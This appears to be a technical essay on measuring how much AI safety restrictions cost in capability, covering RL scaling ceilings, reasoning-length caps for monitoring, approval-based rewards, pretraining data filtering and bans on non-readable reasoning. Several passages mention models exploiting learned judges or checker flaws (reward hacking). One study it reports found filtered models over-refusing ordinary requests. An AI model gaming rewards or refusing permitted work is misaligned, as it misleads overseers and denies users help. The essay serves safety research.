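One of the largest effects came from computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In this kind of training, some processors generate the model's attempts while others update the model, and the two groups compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small mismatches affect the updates. Length penalties, reward normalization, and several other popular choices mostly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling.

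Removing the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, however, hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. The other parts of the recipe apparently made the fix unnecessary at that size, although it still helped Scout. The fix therefore added nine points in one recipe and almost none in another. The effect of a safety restriction could easily vary in the same way, so a cost measured on an older recipe may not apply to a newer one.

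Three runs of the same ScaleRL recipe gave fitted ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The formula also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.71, against 0.61 for the smaller model with similar settings. Longer runs repeated the same problems, so a developer with many more problems might find a different ceiling even with the same model.

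### A restricted run that leads and then falls behind

Suppose both runs start from a pass rate of 0.2 and have B = 1. The unrestricted run has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours. The restricted run has a ceiling of 0.52 but reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Unrestricted | Restricted | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
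| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.47 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| 16,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.51 | +0.08 |

The unrestricted run overtakes the restricted one near 5,100 GPU-hours. A developer who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours, as the first comparisons in the ScaleRL study did, would see no harm from the restriction and perhaps a slight benefit. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the restricted model is about 8 points behind.

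Short runs instead overstate the harm of a restriction that only slows training. If the restricted run has the full ceiling of 0.61 but a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours, it is 7 points behind at 4,000 GPU-hours and only 1.5 points behind at 100,000. A developer judging by the short runs would drop this restriction, even though it does almost no harm at the target scale, and keep the one that does lasting damage.

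Rank reversals of this type occur in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. One in the ScaleRL experiments involves a restriction that resembles a safety rule. A developer might cap the length of a model's reasoning so that people or monitors can check all of it. Khatri and colleagues compared runs that allowed about 14,000 tokens per attempt with runs that allowed about 32,000. The shorter limit gave a fitted ceiling of 0.610 and a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours, compared with 0.645 and about 11,300 GPU-hours for the longer limit.

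If we assume that both runs start at a pass rate of 0.2, the fitted curves put the capped run at 0.49 after 4,000 GPU-hours and the uncapped run at 0.26. The curves don't cross until about 40,000 GPU-hours. The cap eventually lowers the pass rate by 0.035, which is not much larger than the error margin on a single ceiling, but a comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would have shown the capped run ahead by 0.23.

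Runs with larger batches also started slowly but reached a higher ceiling. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training problems was still rising, so a developer should track both measures.

### Whether the ceiling can be measured

Curves other than the sigmoid also fit. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points and there is no ceiling. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

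Up to step 200, the two laws often fit the scores almost equally well. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the sigmoid explained 98.1% of the variation in the mathematics-only run's scores and the log-linear law explained 98.2%. After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law. Scores in the run with coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted them better on most benchmarks.

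The fitted ceilings were also unreliable. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, the mathematics-only run had a fitted ceiling of 1.000, the highest value the fit allowed, while the run with coding problems had 0.904. Judged by these ceilings, a restriction that left out the coding problems would raise the final score by almost 10 points. At step 200, however, the run without them was about a point behind (87.4% against 88.3%). On a coding benchmark, the fitted ceiling for the run with coding problems was 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these values describe the shape of the curve over the fitted range and do not establish long-run ceilings.

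Short runs leave the ceiling so uncertain because curves with very different ceilings can be nearly identical early in training. The unrestricted run above has a ceiling of 0.61. Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, its pass rate never differs by more than 0.002 from that of a run with a ceiling of 0.80, B = 0.834 and a midpoint of about 8,780 GPU-hours. A test with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each can have a sampling error of nearly 0.004, which is too large to distinguish the two runs. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the first run's pass rate is 0.59 and the second's is 0.73. The drop in the ceiling that the developer wants to measure, from 0.61 to 0.52, is smaller than this uncertainty about a single run.

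*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) checks its sigmoid fits by refitting the curve without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, and again after dropping half of the points at random. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%, so the paper treats smaller differences with caution. It also describes the true ceilings as unobservable. Refitting can reveal that a fit depends on a few points, but it can't show that the sigmoid is the right curve, because the wrong curve can also fit stably.

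The cost forecast may be steadier than the forecast of either ceiling. In the example with ceilings of 0.61 and 0.52, a log-linear law drawn through each run's scores at 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours predicts 0.69 and 0.58 at 100,000. Both forecasts are too high, but the predicted cost is 0.11, compared with 0.08 from the sigmoid. A developer who estimates the cost with both laws has a rough range, and can be more confident about whether the cost is positive or negative if the two estimates have the same sign.

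Some tasks may follow neither law. Zheng and colleagues studied agents that learn to play two video games and found that average game score extrapolated poorly, because the size of the rewards doesn't change smoothly as the agents learn. They found accurate laws with a different measure, but in one game the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute over part of the range. Partly for this reason, they argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

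### Pretraining loss as a guide to the final result

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had the same problem with ceilings but found that something else was predictable. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if it found every move of the solution. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but most runs covered only the early part of the curve. Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model gave a sigmoid fit reliable enough to analyze.

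The researchers therefore fitted log-linear laws and looked for what predicted them. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern held across 14 pretraining checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

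This matters for restrictions on earlier stages of training too. If a restriction on architecture raises the pretraining loss, the result after reinforcement learning will probably also be worse, and the developer can estimate by how much before starting any long run. But Shen and colleagues varied only model size and the amount of text, not the architecture or the subject matter, so the relationship they found wouldn't cover a data filter.

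For a restriction on the reward, the restricted and unrestricted runs can start from the same pretrained model, so pretraining loss can't explain a difference between them. But the size of the difference depends on how good that model is. Suppose a restriction removes a quarter of whatever reinforcement learning adds. A weakly pretrained model that would have gained 4 points loses 1, which is hard to detect, while a well-pretrained model that would have gained 20 points loses 5. A small comparison that starts from a weak model can therefore underestimate the restriction's effect on a stronger one, even if the restriction removes the same fraction of the gain at every scale.

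A restriction on reinforcement learning may also matter more as total compute grows. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

### What to expect from step-level and approval-based rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a step-level reward scores the intermediate steps. In *MONA*, the reward for each step is the immediate reward from the task plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximizes this sum one step at a time, so a success at the end does not reinforce the steps that led to it. The model can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

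*VeriGate* (2026) gives reasons to expect such a reward to speed up early learning but limit the performance the model can eventually reach, as in the example. With an outcome reward, a model that fails a long problem learns nothing about which steps were good, whereas step-level rewards give it information throughout. But the judges that score the steps are usually learned models. They can be biased or badly calibrated, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. A checker that compares the final answer with the right one is much harder to exploit.

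According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step-level rewards do no lasting harm if and only if the actions that lead to the highest total step reward are always among those with the best chance of final success. A model that fully optimizes the step rewards will then also get the best final results. If the step rewards reverse the order of the top two actions, the model learns the worse one. If they reward both equally, it may learn either.

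Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. The familiar method succeeds 50% of the time, and the overseer gives it an approval score of 0.8. An unusual method succeeds 60% of the time, but the overseer understands it less well and gives it 0.6. Training on approval alone teaches the model to use the familiar method every time, so its pass rate on these problems approaches 50%, while an unrestricted model's would approach 60%.

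The developer may have intended part of this loss, since an approval-based reward is meant to discourage opaque strategies. But some of those strategies will be both harmless and effective. A better overseer would raise the performance the model can reach, so the loss depends on both the reward and the overseer. An experiment with a weak overseer could therefore overstate the loss that the same rule would cause with a strong one.

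Developers can also mix the two rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trains small models on mathematics with

R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

where R_process is the share of steps that are correct and R_outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It compares values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for λ.

The cost can change abruptly with λ. If approval replaces R_process in the two-method example, the familiar method earns 0.8λ + 0.5(1 − λ) on average and the unusual one earns 0.6 regardless of λ, so the familiar method earns more whenever λ is above one third. A developer who tried weights of 0.9 and 0.5 would find the same ceiling for both and might conclude that the weight doesn't matter. A weight of 0.1 would restore the higher ceiling, but also much of the incentive that the restriction was meant to remove.

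Khatri and colleagues left step-level rewards to future work, so their results don't show whether such a reward would lower a language model's ceiling, or by how much.

### Telling a slower run from a lower ceiling

The developer first needs to score both models by the same measure, which must be independent of the training reward. Accuracy on held-out problems with carefully verified answers is a reasonable choice. Approval is unsuitable because the restricted model was trained to earn it, and so is the unrestricted model's reward if that model has learned to exploit a flaw in the checker.

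The comparison should also account for compute. If the overseer is a model that adds 25% to the compute of each training step, the restricted run gets a fifth fewer steps for the same total compute. Plotting both runs against training steps would hide the overseer's share.

The developer can use both curves to read off how much compute each run needed to reach the same pass rate, without assuming anything about the ceiling. The table shows the GPU-hours for the unrestricted run and the two restricted runs from the earlier example.

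| Pass rate | Unrestricted | Restricted, slower | Restricted, lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,300 | 2,600 | 900 |
| 0.40 | 3,800 | 7,600 | 3,300 |
| 0.50 | 10,900 | 21,800 | 30,000 |
| 0.51 | 12,400 | 24,800 | 62,000 |

The slower run needs twice the unrestricted run's compute in every row. The run with the lower ceiling needs less compute than the unrestricted run at first, then 2.75 times as much to reach 0.50 and 5 times as much to reach 0.51. A ratio that keeps growing is a sign of a lower ceiling but not proof, because the ratio also grows when a restriction lowers B and leaves the ceiling alone. To tell the two apart, the developer has to train until at least one of the curves clearly bends. At four times its midpoint, a run has made 80% of its total gain if B = 1 and 94% if B = 2.

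With a step-level reward, the developer can also plot approval next to the pass rate. If both are still rising, the restricted model may just be learning slowly. If approval keeps rising after the pass rate has flattened, the model is getting better at something other than solving the problems, and more training is unlikely to help.

Another test is to change the reward partway through training. Once the restricted model's pass rate has flattened, the developer continues training two copies of it, one with the step-level reward and one with the outcome reward. If only the second copy improves, the step-level reward was limiting the model. If neither improves, the limit probably lies in the model or the training problems, and an unrestricted run might have leveled off at a similar pass rate.

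A developer can look for reversals before any long run by stopping the model at a step where it has two plausible actions, letting it finish the problem many times from each, and checking whether the action with the higher approval also succeeds more often. Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 200 attempts per action. But the result depends on how well the current model can follow through on each action. A small model might fail with a method that a large one would use successfully, so the overseer's preference for the other method would look correct.

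None of these tests works if one of the runs breaks down. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs usually became unstable when 10–15% of the model's attempts hit the length limit and were cut off, and their performance didn't recover by itself. A restriction that makes a model write longer reasoning could cause this. The drop in performance would look like a very low ceiling, but a longer limit might fix it. Recording how many attempts hit the limit makes the cause easy to see.

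Results also vary with the random seed. With an error margin of 0.02 on each ceiling, one run per recipe isn't enough to detect a loss of 2 points. Comparing the two models problem by problem helps, as it does with answer losses. Zheng and colleagues do something similar with agents in video games. They treat each level as a match, won by the agent with the higher score, and use the wins to give every agent a chess-style Elo rating. In one game, a tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by about 241 points. On the usual Elo scale, a restricted agent that won 45% of its matches against an unrestricted one would be 35 points behind, which corresponds to needing about 40% more compute. But the fitted line for Elo has no ceiling, so this conversion only works if more compute can make up the loss.

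A single pass rate can hide other effects of the restriction. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 14% to 33% but lowered its score on a tool-use test from 31% to 23% and on following instructions from 66% to 60%. A restriction that made this training less effective would probably leave the tool-use and instruction-following scores higher and, as with inverse scaling, appear to improve the model.

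Even a well-measured ceiling belongs to one pretrained model. To forecast the cost at the target scale, the developer can repeat the comparison from several starting models with different pretraining losses and see whether the gap widens as the loss falls. (This doesn't help with long tasks that none of the small models can complete, which is where outcome rewards may add the most.)

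## Estimating the cost of filtering pretraining data

Filtering a subject out of the training text has barely lowered standard benchmark scores in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is only weak evidence about a frontier model, because filtering is most likely to impair expert work close to the filtered subject, which models of this size can hardly do even without filtering.

### Where the boundary goes

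A filter has a forget set, the subject matter it should remove from the model, and a retain set, the subject matter it should leave intact. Only losses on the retain set count as capability cost, so the cost depends on where the developer draws the boundary. Rathi and Radford built a filter to remove medical knowledge, with virology, immunology and human physiology in the forget set and psychiatry, public health and non-medical biochemistry outside it. Losing immunology would count as success for their filter, but as a serious capability cost for a developer who wanted to remove only knowledge of dangerous viruses.

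Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to filter out because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They used biology as the nearby retain set, the subject that filtering was most likely to damage by accident.

### Labelling the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out whole documents to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The simplest version of their filter drops any document containing two or more of these terms. A more careful version runs a small classifier on the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones.

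Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

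Labelling tokens instead of whole documents keeps a lot of harmless text in the training data. Only about 23% of the documents in the paper's corpus contained no medical tokens, so a document filter has to either keep some medical text or remove a lot of non-medical text. The paper's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

### Choosing a threshold

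A classifier gives each token or document a probability of belonging to the forget set, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the forget set (higher recall), but a larger share of what it removes is harmless (lower precision). The harmless text it removes tends to resemble the forget set, so the damage to the retain set should be greatest near its boundary with the forget set.

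A filter can remove a lot of harmless text, as the blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues shows. On a test set that included ordinary web documents, it flagged 98% of the forget set (the documents it was meant to catch), but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to that set. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "phage library" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which are common in ordinary biomedical research.

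A developer also has to weigh the cost against the filter's effectiveness. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, and plotted the loss on medical text against the loss on biology text. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering increased biology loss less than document filtering did. In a second series of models, the more aggressive filters gave a better trade-off between medical and biology loss as the models grew, but they also made performance worse in all domains.

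A single filtering threshold gives one point on this curve. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on data from which filters had removed between 0.9% and 8.4% of documents, and the cost of filtering could differ greatly between the two ends of that range.

### Training the matched pair

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. In both cases, the filtered model uses compute on passages it learns less from, so comparing it with an unfiltered model includes the performance lost from having less text to learn from.

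O'Brien and colleagues matched the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens by repeating a little of the filtered text. In one version they also replaced some of the removed documents with scientific ones that had passed the classifier, to keep the share of science about the same. This is sensible for a developer, but the substitutes may themselves be good training text, so the best unrestricted model might also benefit from more of them.

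Tuning matters here, as in other small comparisons. Rathi and Radford list one set of hyperparameters for each model size, so the filtered and unfiltered models presumably shared it. Sharing hyperparameters could bias the difference in biology loss in either direction, but it can hardly explain the effect on medicine, which is far too large.

To save compute, a developer might test filtering on a partly trained model, filtering only the remaining training data. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Such a test would probably also understate the cost of filtering, since the model has already learned from text near the filter's boundary.

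O'Brien and colleagues' filter used 0.83% of the compute used for training. About 70% of that went on preparing labels and training the classifier, which a developer does once. The rest grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model, so filtering Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens with the same pipeline would take less than 0.1% of the training compute. Frontier models may need better classifiers, however. Rathi and Radford point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that frontier developers will have trouble finding such a labeller.

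### A 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured the filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For their largest models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

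Compute grows with the square of model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so these factors can be converted into ratios of model sizes. On medical text, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million, and the token-filtered model is about as good as an unfiltered one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series is larger than 22 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rest on extrapolating the unfiltered curve to smaller models. Without extrapolation, the models in the series still support a factor of about 900.

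The slowdown grew with model size. If the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models follow power laws in compute C with exponents α_f and α_u, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − α_f/α_u)

The filtered models had the smaller exponent on medicine, so they fell further behind with every increase in compute.

This figure measures the benefit of the filter, but the same formula applies to the retain set, where a much smaller change in the exponent would matter. If the filter lowers the exponent on biology text by 2%, the slowdown grows by a factor of 1.26 for every 100,000-fold increase in compute, which is roughly the gap between the largest of these models and a run of 4·10^25 FLOPs. For a 5% reduction, the factor is 1.78. Rathi and Radford plot the biology losses but do not report a slowdown for them.

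They also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered the score on MMLU's biology questions and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The filtered models' answers to everyday instructions were very slightly worse, but this result comes from a single random seed.

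Models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for these tests to give any signal about the filter. Even at 1.8 billion, models trained on ordinary web text did badly on the relevant benchmarks, so the researchers chose more educational text. The question benchmarks therefore provide evidence at only one size, where the models were barely good enough to take the tests.

Rathi and Radford found another drawback of document filtering when they further trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. A developer who compared only the pretrained models would have seen almost no harm from document filtering.

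### General benchmarks at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, but at only one size. They trained each model first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material, a phase called annealing. The table shows accuracy in percent for each combination of filters. The third column covers biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The last column averages the four general benchmarks.

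| Filter in the first phase | Filter in annealing | Forget-set questions | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
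| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

Three of the four filters raised the model's average score, mostly through gains on Lambada, but a finetuning test gives a reason to doubt those gains. To check whether the models were simply unfamiliar with the question format, the researchers finetuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on the same multiple-choice questions. This cut the filtered model's lead on Lambada from 2.2 points to 0.2. Before finetuning, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% in this test, not the 47.1% in the table.

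On MMLU, the gap between the same two models widened after the finetuning, from 1.0 to 2.0 points in favour of the unfiltered model. MMLU is also the only general benchmark in the table on which every filtered model did worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. It has about 14,000 questions, so the larger drops probably aren't due to chance in which questions were included. They might be due to differences between random seeds, since each row of the table appears to be a single run.

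An average over MMLU's 57 topics can also hide a large loss on a few of them. Four of the topics cover biology, virology and genetics. If a 1.7-point drop came entirely from those four and every topic counted equally, the model would have lost about 24 points on each. A model that had scored 45% on them would then score below chance, so some of the drop must come from other topics or be noise. But a loss of 10 points on each of the four would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues did score high-school and college biology separately, and they describe the effects on general capabilities as minor.

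Their filters remove a significant amount of text, which they say may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover. They trained the models only until the unfiltered one answered half of the forget-set benchmark correctly, and they leave how the effects change with scale to future work.

### Other filtering studies

Anthropic ran a similar experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and they report that it preserved beneficial capabilities. An unofficial summary of the paper lists a drop in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is consistent with a one-third cut in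 that advantage if chance is 25%. It lists MMLU, code and prose as the tests on which performance held up.

The 2.9-point drop is small because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, but it is a third of that margin. If the filter had also removed a third of the model's ability in a related harmless subject where it was equally weak, its score on a specialist test would have fallen by about 3 points, and the change in an average over many subjects would have been too small to notice.

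*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the Anthropic results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. The agreement makes it less likely that either team's finding about general benchmarks was a fluke, but it provides no evidence about expert work near the boundary if neither team measured it.

Another approach, gradient routing, avoids discarding text. Rathi and Radford describe the method, which Shilov and colleagues developed in a 2025 paper on knowledge localization. It trains a model to store the unwanted knowledge in a separate part of itself, which a developer can delete after training. In principle it tolerates labelling errors better than a filter, because the model learns to store what it learns from unlabelled text on the same subject in the right part. That should reduce the need for a low threshold, so less harmless text near the boundary is lost.

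A developer could measure part of the performance lost to gradient routing from one training run, by testing the model before and after the deletion. This would miss whatever the model lost by having to keep the knowledge separate, so measuring the full loss still takes a second run without gradient routing.

### A small average and a large local loss

A scaling law predicts that removing a small share of the training data barely raises the average loss. Suppose a developer has no spare text to replace what a filter removes, so the model trains on 5% fewer tokens. The data term of the loss, b/D^β, then rises by a factor of (1/0.95)^β, which is an increase of 1.4% if β is 0.28 and 1.9% with the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.366. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.075, so the loss rises by roughly 0.001.

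The calculation assumes that the filter removes text at random, but no safety filter does. For example, immunology is a specialist subject closely related to the forget set of a filter aimed at dangerous viruses. Suppose immunology text makes up 0.5% of the corpus, or 7 billion tokens, and the filter wrongly removes 60% of it. If the model could learn immunology only from immunology text, the same constants would give a data term for that subject of 0.52 before filtering and 0.73 after.

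The loss on immunology has then risen by 0.21, but the average loss over all text has risen by only 0.001, about as much as in the random case, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If the rise on immunology also holds on the tokens of correct answers, and errors on those tokens are independent, a 20-token answer becomes about 60 times less likely to be entirely right. A rise of 0.001 spread evenly over all subjects would make such an answer only 2% less likely to be entirely right.

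The estimate of 0.21 is probably too high. A model learns some immunology from general biology and chemistry, and the remaining 40% of the text may repeat most of what the filter removed. Still, the example shows that a filter with a negligible average effect can seriously damage one profession's work.

Small models would show this damage in their loss on immunology text but not in their performance on expert tasks. A model with a billion parameters cannot plan a vaccine trial or work out why an antibody test failed, whatever text it has read, so a floor effect would hide the cost. (The gap in loss would not give the size of the gap in ability either, because the two models have read different text.)

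### Reasons to expect a small cost at the frontier

Filtering barely changed retain scores at any size the researchers tested. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored slightly lower on biology, with no visible drop elsewhere. At 6.9 billion parameters, the filtered models' general averages stayed within 2 points of the unfiltered model's and were more often higher than lower. Chen and colleagues found the same on their benchmarks. If filtering did broad damage that grew quickly with scale, some sign of it should have appeared at these sizes.

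The cost near the boundary may also shrink as models grow. Rathi and Radford argue that larger models learn more from each example, so they can learn the retain set from the text left by an aggressive filter. This would explain why aggressive filters looked better in their larger models. They also suggest that very large models might learn the forget set from the few examples a filter misses, in which case both the benefit and the cost of the filter would fall.

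Search tools may also recover some of the loss. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered nearly as well as unfiltered ones. They suggest that a company could let trusted users connect the model to a database of the knowledge that was filtered out. However, their questions tested only whether the models could look up facts, which is easier than exercising judgement in a field missing from the training data.

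On balance, the evidence suggests that filters of this type would slightly reduce a frontier model's average performance, probably by well under 2 points on general benchmarks. It doesn't support a specific estimate for expert work near the filter's boundary. The loss there could be close to zero if large models fill the gaps from neighbouring text, or large enough to make the model useless to some specialists.

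### Retain-side tests that would narrow the range

The useful measurement that takes the least compute is the loss on text at different distances from the boundary. The classifier assigns a probability to every passage, so a developer can sort held-out text into groups, from passages that look nothing like the forget set to passages just below the threshold, and compare the two models' loss on each group. Models from about 60 million to 7 billion parameters would be enough, since loss has no floor effect. A gap that appears only in the groups nearest the threshold means that filtering made the model worse only on text close to what the filter removes.

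Testing whether that gap grows requires models of several sizes. Suppose the unfiltered loss is about 3 and falls as C^−0.05, and the filter lowers the exponent on biology by 2%, as in the earlier example. The gap would then grow by about 0.02 between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, three seeds of each recipe at both ends would measure that growth to within about 0.006. Extrapolating over another 100,000-fold increase in compute would put the extra slowdown between 1.2 and 1.35 times, which is still imprecise but much narrower than the present range.

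A control run, in which the developer removes the same share of tokens at random, would show how much of the filtered model's drop in performance comes from having less text of any kind. If the control model does as badly on biology as the filtered one, the drop comes from having less text, and adding text from any source should reduce it. If only the filtered model does badly, the developer needs a more precise filter.

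Multiple-choice tests become useful at around 2 billion parameters, but they need more questions than the usual benchmarks contain. MMLU's high-school and college biology topics together have fewer than 500 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1 point. Both models should first get the same finetuning on the question format, since the results on Lambada and MMLU changed once the models had it.

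The questions also need checking for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46% on their forget-set benchmark, and that three other models could answer 32% of the questions without seeing them. The strictest filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on those questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. A retain test with the same flaw could misstate the cost of filtering just as badly.

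For expert work, a developer can train filtered and unfiltered models with about 7 billion parameters and measure how well each predicts solutions written by specialists in fields close to the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours of time on an advanced GPU for each run of that size, so three seeds of each recipe would take about 94,000 hours. At least one more pair should be large enough for the unfiltered model to solve perhaps a third of the expert problems. Both models in that pair should attempt the problems with and without reference texts in the prompt, because a loss that disappears with the texts matters much less to people who use the model with a search tool.

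## Restrictions on abilities that small models do not have

If two small models both lack an ability, comparing them can't show how much a restriction would damage that ability in a large model. Restrictions proposed against scheming often have this problem because they affect abilities that small models barely have, such as long reasoning and AI research. A developer can still estimate or limit the cost, but only by assuming something that experiments on the small models can't confirm.

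### What a measured cost of zero shows

Suppose a developer gives two small models 1,000 questions with four options each, and both score 25%, the score expected from guessing. The standard error of each score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the models guess independently, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 1.9 points. A measured difference of zero is therefore compatible with a true difference of up to about 3.8 points in either direction.

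That range applies only to these two small models. With 100,000 questions, it would shrink to about 0.4 points. But if an unrestricted model at the target scale would score 85%, the restriction could still lower its score by up to 60 points, and testing the small models on more questions would not rule out any of that loss.

Suppose the developer initially sees a 30% chance that the restriction will lower performance by 40 points at the target scale and a 70% chance that it will have no effect on it. In both cases the small models would guess, so the measured difference would be close to zero. The result is equally likely either way, so the developer should still put the chance of a 40-point loss at 30%.

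When scores are near chance, a test can also miss the complete loss of a very weak ability. If the unrestricted model can solve 1% of the questions and answers the rest at random, it scores 25.75%. A restriction that removed this ability would lower the score by 0.75 points, and the developer would need about 27,000 questions for the drop to reach two standard errors.

Tests that ask for a finished piece of work can look more precise. If neither model completes any of 1,000 programming tasks, each one's true success rate is probably below 0.3%, and so is the difference between them. This is still no evidence about a model that can do the tasks. (Finetuning can reveal an ability early, but only in models that are already fairly close to having it.)

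### Reasoning in text or in internal vectors

A rule that keeps reasoning in readable text affects a model's ability to solve problems that take many steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next token. For a longer problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Developers have two main ways of making a model do more of this work internally:

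- **Loops**, also called recurrent depth, send the model's internal numbers through some of the same layers again before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that goes through its middle two layers three times, which amounts to eight layers of processing.
- **Continuous thoughts** replace written steps with vectors, which the model feeds back to itself as input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods. COCONUT gradually replaces parts of the written reasoning with vectors during training, and CODI trains a model to compress its written reasoning into them.

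A strict rule would forbid both, while a looser one might allow a few loops as long as the model still has to write down most of its reasoning.

The largest openly described looped models have about 3 billion parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) names two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, that often perform as well as much larger ordinary models. But every loop adds compute, and *SMELT* (2026) points out that most comparisons match models by parameter count rather than compute. Such comparisons overstate how much performance a ban on loops would sacrifice.

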